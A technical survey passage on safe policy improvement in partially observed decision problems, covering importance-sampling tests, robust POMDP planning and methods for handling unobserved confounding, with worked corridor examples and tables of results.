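Suppose the log contains m runs of the baseline, and let G be the discounted sum of rewards in a run, its return. To estimate the performance of another policy π, importance sampling multiplies each return by the weight

w = ∏_t π(a_t | h_t) / π_β(a_t | h_t)

and averages the results over the m runs. A run that π would produce twice as often as the baseline counts double, and a run that π would never produce counts as zero.

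The probability of a complete run, including its hidden states, is

Pr(run | π) = [ Pr(s₀, z₀) ∏_t T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) O(z_{t+1} | s_{t+1}, a_t) ] · ∏_t π(a_t | h_t).

The learner cannot calculate the part in brackets, because it depends on the hidden states. But this part is the same for every policy, as Shelton points out, so it cancels when we divide the run's probability under π by its probability under the baseline. Only w remains, and w contains nothing but recorded observations and actions. Therefore

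Σ Pr(run | π_β) · w · G = Σ Pr(run | π) · G = ρ(π, M∗),

where the sums are over all possible runs. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is correct on average over logs.

This argument does not require a memory node or an observation to summarize the past. It would hold even if a machine's wear depended on its entire history, because the terms in brackets cancel regardless of their values.

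Importance sampling gives the correct value of 0.5 for always turning left in the corridor with the cue, where the model based on observations predicted 0.9. Left turns have a weight of 1/0.9 after a left sign and 1/0.1 = 10 after a right sign, and right turns have a weight of 0. In 1,000 runs, the 450 rewarded left turns contribute 450/0.9 = 500, and the 50 left turns after a right sign contribute nothing because they earn no reward, so the average is 500/1,000 = 0.5.

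### What the weights require

The weights must use the probabilities with which the baseline actually chose its actions. If an analyst used the corridor baseline's average probability of turning left, 0.5, each left turn would get a weight of 2, and the estimate would again be 0.9. The analyst therefore still has to record or replay the baseline's memory.

If nobody recorded the logger's action probabilities, the analyst can estimate them from the log. In *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues study why using the history to estimate these probabilities can reduce the mean squared error of the value estimate, even when the logger had no memory. The guarantees below assume exact weights, so they do not directly apply when the probabilities are estimated.

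The baseline must also have some chance of taking any action that the new policy might take in the same situation. Otherwise, some of the new policy's runs can never appear in the log, and the estimate in effect counts their return as 0. If returns lie between 0 and 1, this can only bias the estimate downward, so a lower bound on performance stays valid but becomes looser. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves this.

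Finally, the environment must keep behaving as it did when the log was recorded. If customers' habits or a machine's surroundings change, the guarantee is only approximate.

### A proof checked by computer

*Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yeager, Moss and colleagues, 2022) proves the method correct for POMDPs in HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proof shifts the average from the new policy's runs to the baseline's, cancels the hidden dynamics, sums over the hidden states, and then averages over the logged runs. It took about five person-months and 10,000 lines of code. It covers discrete actions, continuous actions and mixtures of the two, such as an insulin dose that varies randomly between two fixed limits, each of which has positive probability.

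Yeager and colleagues' policies choose each action from the current observation alone, so the theorem does not directly cover policies with memory. For finite problems, one could extend it by including the history so far in both the hidden state and each observation, so that a policy based on the current observation could use the whole past. They do not do this.

They also proved a confidence bound. If all weighted returns lie between L and U, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

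ρ(π, M∗) ≥ average of wG − (U − L) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

Yeager and colleagues state that if the baseline's performance also lies below this bound with probability 1 − ε, the new policy is better with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ε). This product is correct if the two bounds come from independent data. If both come from the same log, the guaranteed probability is 1 − δ − ε, which is 0.90 instead of 0.9025 when δ and ε are both 0.05.

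### Testing a single candidate

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use such bounds to decide whether to replace a policy:

1. Put one fifth of the logged runs into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches a required level ρ₋. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

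If the analyst tests only one candidate, the probability of returning a policy whose performance is below ρ₋ is at most δ. Testing two on the same data and deploying whichever passed could double the error probability, and a search through thousands would almost certainly find one that passed by luck.

The guarantee limits how often the procedure deploys a bad policy, not the share of bad policies among those it deploys. If the search nearly always produced bad candidates, most of the few that passed could be bad.

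The training step may use any offline learning algorithm, but Thomas and colleagues prefer one that predicts whether a candidate will pass the safety test. When there is little data, they also restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. If the new policy's share is one half and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture must take that action with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose the share by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set.

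In their experiments, ρ₋ is an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and this estimate may be wrong. To get a guarantee relative to the baseline, the operator can compute an upper bound on the baseline's performance from the baseline's own returns, which need no importance weights. The operator deploys the candidate only if its lower bound is no more than ζ below the baseline's upper bound. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, this rule gives the safe policy improvement guarantee.

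Operators may also want to repeat the procedure as new data come in. The original paper bounded the probability of at least one error in k rounds by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound for ten rounds is 50%.

### Taming the largest weights

A few huge weights can make the confidence bound useless. Thomas and colleagues show this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 20 decisions per run, a weighted return could exceed a billion, but the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality, which Yeager and colleagues use in their proof, depends on the largest possible value, so it gives a lower bound of −5.8 million for a quantity that cannot be negative.

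Thomas and colleagues instead cut off every weighted return at a limit c, so that Y = min(wG, c). Cutting off large values can only lower the average, so a lower bound for Y is also one for performance. With Ȳ and V as the average and sample variance of Y, they obtain

ρ(π, M∗) ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / m ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

A small c discards much of the average, and a large c increases the last term. They choose c using 5% of the data and compute the bound on the rest. On Mountain Car, the best c was about 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

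With this bound, the test procedure found improvements on Mountain Car from 900 runs, or 400 with cross-validation. Approximate bounds, based on a t-test or on resampling the data, needed fewer runs. Their error rate can exceed the permitted level, although the measured rate on Mountain Car stayed below 0.6% when 5% was allowed.

Advertising required far more data. In a simulator built from a company's website data, the existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per run of 20 decisions and the new one 0.086. It took 2 million runs to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, partly because clicks are rare.

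### The price of long runs

If the new policy is deterministic, a logged run is usable only if the baseline happened to take the new policy's action at every step. All other runs have a weight of zero. The usable share falls exponentially with the length of the run:

| Chance of a match per step | 3 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1.4 | 1 in 8.2 | 1 in 38,000 |
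| 0.99 | 1 in 1.03 | 1 in 1.2 | 1 in 2.7 |

The machine that always looks the same belongs in the first row if its baseline runs or services it at random and the new policy always runs it. For 20 steps and returns between 0 and 1, bringing the margin from Hoeffding's inequality down to 0.1 would take about 165 trillion runs. If the log has no usable run, every weighted return is zero, so cutting off the weights does not help. Insulin doses before meals are a more promising case because Yeager and colleagues treat each day as a separate run with three decisions.

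Smaller changes to the policy require much less data. If the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy uses 0.6 and 0.4, the average squared weight after 20 steps is 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2. A log of 1,000 runs is then about as informative as 450 runs of the new policy. Steps where the two policies agree don't change the weights.

For this reason, importance sampling does very well in the corridor. The only decision that matters is the turn, so a policy that always follows the cue has weights of 1/0.9 for correct turns and 0 for wrong ones. Suppose a test set of 800 runs contains 720 correct turns. With δ = 0.05 and c = 1/0.9, the formula above gives a lower bound of 0.956 for the new policy, and the corresponding upper bound for the baseline is 0.940. The new policy is therefore better than the baseline with 90% confidence. The baseline bootstrapping bound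 would need about 13 million samples of each turn just to reduce its error term to 0.1.

Maintenance logs are less suitable because the method needs many separate runs, and one machine's log over ten years is a single run with hundreds of decisions. Laroche and colleagues also name high variance and failure over long horizons as the drawbacks of importance sampling compared with their own method.

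Shelton reduces the variance by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This biases the estimate toward the logging policy's performance. Thomas and colleagues use the same kind of estimate to choose a candidate policy, because bias at that step cannot break the guarantee, but they do not use it to test the candidate.

Another remedy is to weight each reward only by the most recent decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) analyzes this method, called partial history importance weighting, for systems in which the influence of the past gradually fades. Its error shrinks polynomially with the amount of data. For the machine that always looks the same, the reward depends only on the last two actions. A quarter of all pairs of successive steps in the log consist of two runs of the machine,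 and the second run always earns nothing. The estimated long-run reward from always running it is therefore 0, which is correct. But the analyst has to know how quickly the influence of the past fades, which is again an assumption about the environment. Without such assumptions, the exponential data requirement is unavoidable in general, and Zhang and Jiang prove related limits for model-free methods.

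### Planning against the worst model

A robust POMDP specifies an interval for each transition probability instead of a single number. For example, an engineer may know that servicing a worn machine restores it with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The uncertainty set contains every POMDP whose probabilities lie within these intervals. The aim is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost over this set.

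*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between two steps. The first computes a finite-state controller for one POMDP in the set. The second finds a POMDP in the set on which that controller performs as badly as possible, and the next round starts from that POMDP. If every new controller improved on the last and the second step always found the true worst case, the process would converge to a local optimum.

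Their algorithm, rFSCNet, uses a recurrent neural network for the first step. A fast approximate planner generates example runs for the current POMDP, and the network learns to imitate the planner's choices. Clustering the network's internal states then produces the memory nodes of a controller. rFSCNet doesn't have to fix the memory's structure in advance, whereas Simão and colleagues keep the baseline's structure.

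The second step evaluates the controller on pairs of hidden state and memory node:

V(s, n) = C(s, n) + max_P Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) V(s′, n′).

Here C(s, n) is the expected cost of the controller's next action, and P ranges over the probabilities that the intervals allow. The maximum may use different probabilities for the same hidden state at different memory nodes, although a real machine's probabilities do not depend on the controller's node. Galesloot and colleagues prove that the resulting cost is therefore never below the true worst-case cost. A linear program then picks one fixed set of probabilities that is bad for the controller across all its nodes, which gives a single POMDP for the next round.

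rFSCNet is not guaranteed to improve from round to round, because training the network may fail to improve the controller. But it evaluates every controller it extracts and keeps the best, so the final controller has a reliable upper bound on its cost.

Galesloot and colleagues tested rFSCNet on an aircraft collision problem and three grid worlds with moving adversaries, using 20 random seeds. They compared it with an earlier method based on sequential convex programming, which requires the user to fix the number of memory nodes:

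| Worst-case cost | Aircraft | Evade |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, with the state fully visible | 94.24 | 31.19 |
| Earlier method, 3 nodes | 116.03 | 37.97 |
| Earlier method, 9 nodes | 116.58 | 39.78 |
| rFSCNet, at most 9 nodes, median | 103.30 | 37.61 |

The earlier method did worse than rFSCNet on all four problems when it used nine nodes, but with three nodes it did better on one, a grid world called Intercept. Success in Intercept depends on gathering information. The planner that trains rFSCNet's network does this poorly because it assumes that the state will be visible after one step.

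Training against the worst case was not always necessary. Some networks trained on ordinary models did better on Evade, and a network trained on the upper ends of the intervals did slightly better on Avoid, another grid world. Training on other models gave very poor results on Avoid, and a planner would not know beforehand which model to use.

### From a worst case to a comparison with the baseline

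A better worst case does not imply an improvement on the baseline. Suppose the uncertainty set contains just two models, in which the policies have these values:

| | Model A | Model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| New policy | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A robust planner prefers the new policy. If model B is the true one, performance falls by 5.

A guarantee relative to the baseline would first require sets, such as intervals, that contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. A log of observations generally cannot provide these sets, but they could come from physical knowledge or from dismantling some machines to see their condition. The sets could instead cover the probabilities of the finite-history model, which the learner can estimate from counts, but the guarantee would again depend on the memory being sufficient.

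The planner would also have to compare the two policies within each model and ensure that

min_M [ ρ(π_I, M) − ρ(π_β, M) ] ≥ −ζ,

where M ranges over the set. In the example the minimum is −5. Evaluating each controller separately does not give this number, because the worst model for one may not be the worst for the other.

Existing tools allow a cruder test. Galesloot and colleagues note that their results extend to the best case, so one could check whether the new policy's worst value is at most ζ below the baseline's best. Passing this test would be sufficient, but the test is very strict. In the example, the baseline's value ranges from 3 to 10, so even an exact copy of the baseline would fail for any ζ below 7.

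### Choosing between the methods

| | Baseline bootstrapping | Importance sampling with a test | Worst-case planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Estimated from the log | None | A set of models with hidden states |
| Condition on memory | Node and observation must predict as well as the full history | None | None, since the planner knows the hidden states in each model |
| Knowledge of the baseline | Its memory update and action probabilities | The probability of every logged action | None |
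| Data | More than N∧ samples of each action it changes | Many separate runs that the new policy could have produced | None, apart from any used to set the intervals |
| Output | The baseline's controller with new action probabilities | A policy that passed the test, or "No Solution Found" | A controller and a ceiling on its cost |
| Guarantee | At most ζ below the baseline, with probability 1 − δ | At most a probability δ of deploying a policy below the required level | Cost within the ceiling for every model in the set |

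An operator with many short runs can combine the first two methods by using baseline bootstrapping to produce a candidate policy and importance sampling to test it. In the simplified Voicemail problem, bootstrapping with too little memory produced a policy much worse than the baseline. If runs have a maximum length, a test with the baseline's value as the required level would accept this policy with probability at most δ. An operator who made a mistake about memory would then usually miss an improvement rather than adopt a worse policy. When runs are long, the same test would reject many good policies because their lower bounds would be too low.

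## When the baseline used information that the data lack

Baseline bootstrapping and importance sampling both assume that the baseline acts only on the recorded history. Suppose the baseline in the corridor sees the cue but the log does not record it. The baseline's memory then can't be reconstructed from the log either, because replaying the update rule requires the cue.

The baseline still earns 0.9, which the operator can confirm from the average reward. A new policy that uses only the information recorded in the log cannot identify the cued side, so it turns the correct way half the time and earns 0.5, however much memory it has.

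More data cannot close this gap, because a different environment would produce the same logs. In that environment there is no cue, the baseline turns at random, and either turn pays 1 with probability 0.9. Always turning left earns 0.9 there but 0.5 in the true environment. In 1,000 logged runs, the baseline turned left 500 times and was rewarded 450 times for doing so. The log doesn't record what a left turn would have earned in the 500 runs where the baseline turned right, so the value of always turning left could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95.

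The importance sampling test does not protect the operator either. The earlier baseline, which always follows a left cue but follows a right cue only 80% of the time, earns 0.9. When the weights are based on the observed frequencies of the turns, the estimated return of always turning right is 1.0. With enough runs, this policy passes the test, but it earns only 0.5 when deployed.

Zhang and Jiang call a POMDP confounded if the logger acts on the hidden state, and their results on data requirements exclude this case.

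### The patient and the chart

Medicine is the standard example. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that clinicians rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, little of which is coded in the electronic record.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe a case in which data missing such information misled doctors. An observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomized trial, the disease became so much more common among women on the therapy that researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

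Software can have the same problem. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) trained a program on recordings of a skilled Pong player but hid the opponent's position from the program. The skilled player tends to aim for the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so center shots look better in the recordings than they are.

If the baseline is software, a simple remedy is to have it record the probability of each action when it acts. Importance sampling with those probabilities stays correct even if the log lacks the information the baseline used. A clinician usually cannot supply these probabilities.

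### Observations that stand in for the hidden state

Proxy-variable methods recover values from observations related to the hidden state. Suppose one lamp is just before the junction and another is at the junction. Each points to the cued side 80% of the time, independently of the other, and the log records both. The baseline ignores them and follows the cue.

To evaluate always turning left, the learner first looks only at the logged left turns:

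| First lamp | Second lamp points left | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| left | 78.4% | 0.973 |
| right | 61.5% | 0.692 |

It then looks for two numbers, b(left) and b(right), one for each reading of the second lamp, whose average equals the average reward in both rows:

0.784 b(left) + 0.216 b(right) = 0.973

0.615 b(left) + 0.385 b(right) = 0.692

The solution is b(left) = 4/3 and b(right) = −1/3. Over all runs the second lamp points each way half the time, so b averages ½ · 4/3 − ½ · 1/3 = 0.5, the correct value. The average is correct because b averages 1 when the cued side is left and 0 when it is right, which is what a left turn would earn in each case. Researchers call b a bridge function.

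Lu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions by a baseline that acts on the hidden state. For new policies that use only the latest observation, the previous observation serves as the first proxy and the current one as the second. Their main assumptions are:

- Given the hidden state and the action, the first proxy carries no further information about the reward or the second proxy.
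- Given the hidden state, the second proxy carries no further information about the logged action.
- Bridge functions exist. With finitely many states, it is enough that each proxy's probabilities, arranged in a matrix with one row per hidden state, have rank |S|.
- The log covers the best policy in the class under consideration.

Without the lamps, the corridor fails the rank condition because the junction looks the same on both sides. The second assumption would fail if the baseline also used the lamp at the junction. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) uses additional proxies for the reward so that the baseline can act on both observed and hidden states.

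Lu and colleagues' estimator has four steps:

1. For each candidate policy, write down the equations that link the bridge function at each step to the reward and to the next step's bridge function.
2. Measure how badly a set of bridge functions violates these equations, using the test function that exposes the largest violation. Keep every set that comes close to the smallest achievable violation.
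3. Take the lowest policy value that any remaining set implies.
4. Return the candidate policy for which this lowest value is highest.

If the chosen function classes are rich enough, the performance gap between the policy and the best one in its class shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of runs. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many runs.

This guarantee does not involve the baseline. In the corridor with lamps, the best policy that sees only the lamps earns 0.8. Even if the method found this policy, the operator would earn 0.1 less by adopting it than by keeping the baseline.

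Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, object that the data cannot verify the assumptions behind proxy methods and that the equations are hard to solve reliably. For example, if each lamp were right only 55% of the time, b would take the values 5.5 and −4.5, so small errors in the observed frequencies would cause large errors in the estimate. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops an estimator for policies that use the history, but it too assumes that bridge functions exist.

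### Limiting the hidden influence

In sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden information influenced the logged actions, then calculates the worst policy value consistent with that limit. This does not require recovering the hidden information.

Kallus and Zhou do this for single decisions. Let ẽ be the probability of an action given only the recorded features, and e its probability given the hidden information as well. They assume that

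1/Γ ≤ [e / (1 − e)] / [ẽ / (1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ.

At Γ = 1 there is no hidden influence. In the corridor, ẽ is 0.5 and e is either 0.9 or 0.1, so the assumption holds when Γ is at least 9.

The correct weight for a logged left turn, 1/e, must lie between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. In the worst case, the rewarded turns have the lowest weight and the unrewarded ones the highest. If we divide by the sum of the weights, as Kallus and Zhou do, the policy of always turning left has a worst-case value of 9/(9 + Γ). *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bound by also requiring the weights of the left turns to add up to the total number of runs.

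| Γ | Kallus and Zhou | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The value of 0.31 is needlessly pessimistic, since the log alone shows that always turning left earns at least 0.45.

Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a stated baseline π₀. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true loss relative to π₀ exceeds the calculated worst case by at most a term that shrinks as n^(−1/2). If π₀ is one of the candidates, the calculated worst-case loss is never positive, because the algorithm can choose π₀. This is close to the guarantee of safe policy improvement, but it assumes that hidden influence is limited rather than absent.

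However, π₀ must be a rule based on recorded features, such as treating nobody or following a written guideline. The corridor's real baseline is not such a rule. The method could guarantee doing no worse than tossing a coin at the junction, which earns 0.5, but the operator already earns 0.9.

The proof also requires every action to have some chance of occurring whatever the hidden information is. The baseline that never turns right after a left cue violates this. All its logged right turns earned a reward, so no reweighting can bring their average reward below 1.0, and for every Γ the method would overrate the policy that always turns right.

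Hess and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, measuring the improvement over a random policy. They set Γ to its true value, which an operator would have to guess:

| True Γ | Standard weighting | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Kallus and Zhou's method falls back on π₀ as Γ grows. Hess and colleagues count this as a weakness, but the caution is useful to an operator who is satisfied with π₀. Hess and colleagues also bound the loss relative to π₀, but they bound the two policies separately, so even an exact copy of π₀ can fail their test. In Kallus and Zhou's formula, a copy always has a loss of zero.

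### When hidden information affects many decisions

Small hidden influences on the logger's actions add up over a sequence. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss alone determines the outcome, 0 or 1, and also makes one of two actions slightly more likely at every step. Suppose the logger takes that action with probability 0.59 after one result and 0.41 after the other. The true value of always taking it is 0.5, but importance sampling that ignores the coin gives 0.59 for a single decision and 0.97 for a sequence of ten. Collecting more data does not remove this error.

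They therefore derive useful bounds only for cases where hidden information affects one known decision. Their example is sepsis, where the first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded conditions but later treatment follows a protocol. In a simulator, they compared always giving antibiotics at the start with never doing so. Their bounds favored antibiotics up to a Γ of 5.6, at which the hidden information could move the probability of giving antibiotics between about 0.30 and 0.70. A simpler bound favored antibiotics only up to a Γ of 1.75. Their Γ compares the odds of an action under two values of the hidden information, so the corridor would need a Γ of 81 instead of 9.

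Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow hidden information to influence the baseline's actions at every step, and they compute policies as well as bounds, but they assume that the hidden information does not carry over from one step to the next. This assumption would fail if a technician acted on the sound of a worn bearing, because the bearing would still be worn the following week.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim make a similar assumption but need no Γ. For every action that the logger did not take, they assume the lowest possible reward r_min and the worst next state:

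Q(s, a) = P(a | s) · [ R̃(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T̃(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] + (1 − P(a | s)) · [ r_min + γ min_s′ V(s′) ],

where V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) in state s. In the corridor, this gives either turn a value of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, a valid lower bound. It also handles the baseline that never turns right after a left cue, giving 0.4 for always turning right.

The drawback is extreme caution over long sequences. If a reward of 1 requires ten particular actions, each of which the logger takes half the time, the bound can fall to about 0.001. Even so, the method outperformed standard deep Q-learning on twelve Atari games with hidden information, though the experiments compared it only with other learners and not with the player that produced the data.

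### Keeping the baseline as a running system

The learner cannot copy a baseline that uses unrecorded information, but the operator can keep running that baseline and estimate its value from the average return in the log.

The simplest fallback is the deployment rule from the importance sampling test, which keeps the baseline unless the new policy's lower bound is high enough. Lu and colleagues' pessimistic estimates or any of the sensitivity methods could supply the lower bound if their assumptions hold. Namkoong and colleagues suggest the logger's performance as one threshold. But the choice of Γ matters. In the corridor, with ζ = 0.1 and unlimited data, a rule that used the tighter bound with any Γ up to 3 would accept the policy of always turning left, and the operator would lose 0.4.

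An operator can also keep the baseline for only some cases. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) trains a router that sends each case either to the human who made the logged decisions or to an algorithm. The logged outcomes show how well the human does on each kind of case, and a sensitivity bound gives the algorithm's worst case. In the paper's illustration, the human achieves an average benefit of 1.2. Always choosing one treatment appears to achieve 1.6 but actually achieves 1.0. With Γ = 4, the worst case for that treatment is also 1.0, below the human's 1.2, so the router leaves the decision to the human.

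One version of the objective measures improvement over the human directly. Sending every case to the human gives an improvement of zero, so the highest achievable worst-case improvement is never negative, apart from estimation error. For single decisions, this allows a fallback on the real baseline, which baseline bootstrapping cannot provide. The fallback requires the human to remain available and keep deciding in the same way.

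*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) does something similar for sequences of decisions. Its policies follow the human until switching to an algorithm becomes worthwhile, and the time of the switch can differ between patients. The options include never switching and switching at the start, so the best such policy is at least as good as both the human alone and the best algorithm alone. In the corridor, the best policy never switches before the turn.

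The policy may also use the human's intended treatment, which can reveal unrecorded information. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) uses the same idea. If the corridor's baseline turned the wrong way 90% of the time, a policy that reversed each intended turn would earn 0.9. Laurendeau and colleagues stop asking for the human's intentions after the switch, because people have little reason to report their choices carefully once those choices no longer count.

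Their guarantee applies to the best policy of this kind. An ordinary log may not be enough to identify that policy, because it doesn't record what would have happened if someone had overruled the human in the same situation. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore propose modifying the experiment or stating assumptions under which observational data are sufficient. Their running example is a 630-patient trial of back pain treatments that did not record what the physicians would have recommended. They consider combining it with hypothetical records of 1,000 patients whose physicians chose the treatment. The combined policy would leave the first treatment to the physician and choose the second, three months later, based on the patient's data and the physician's recommendation.
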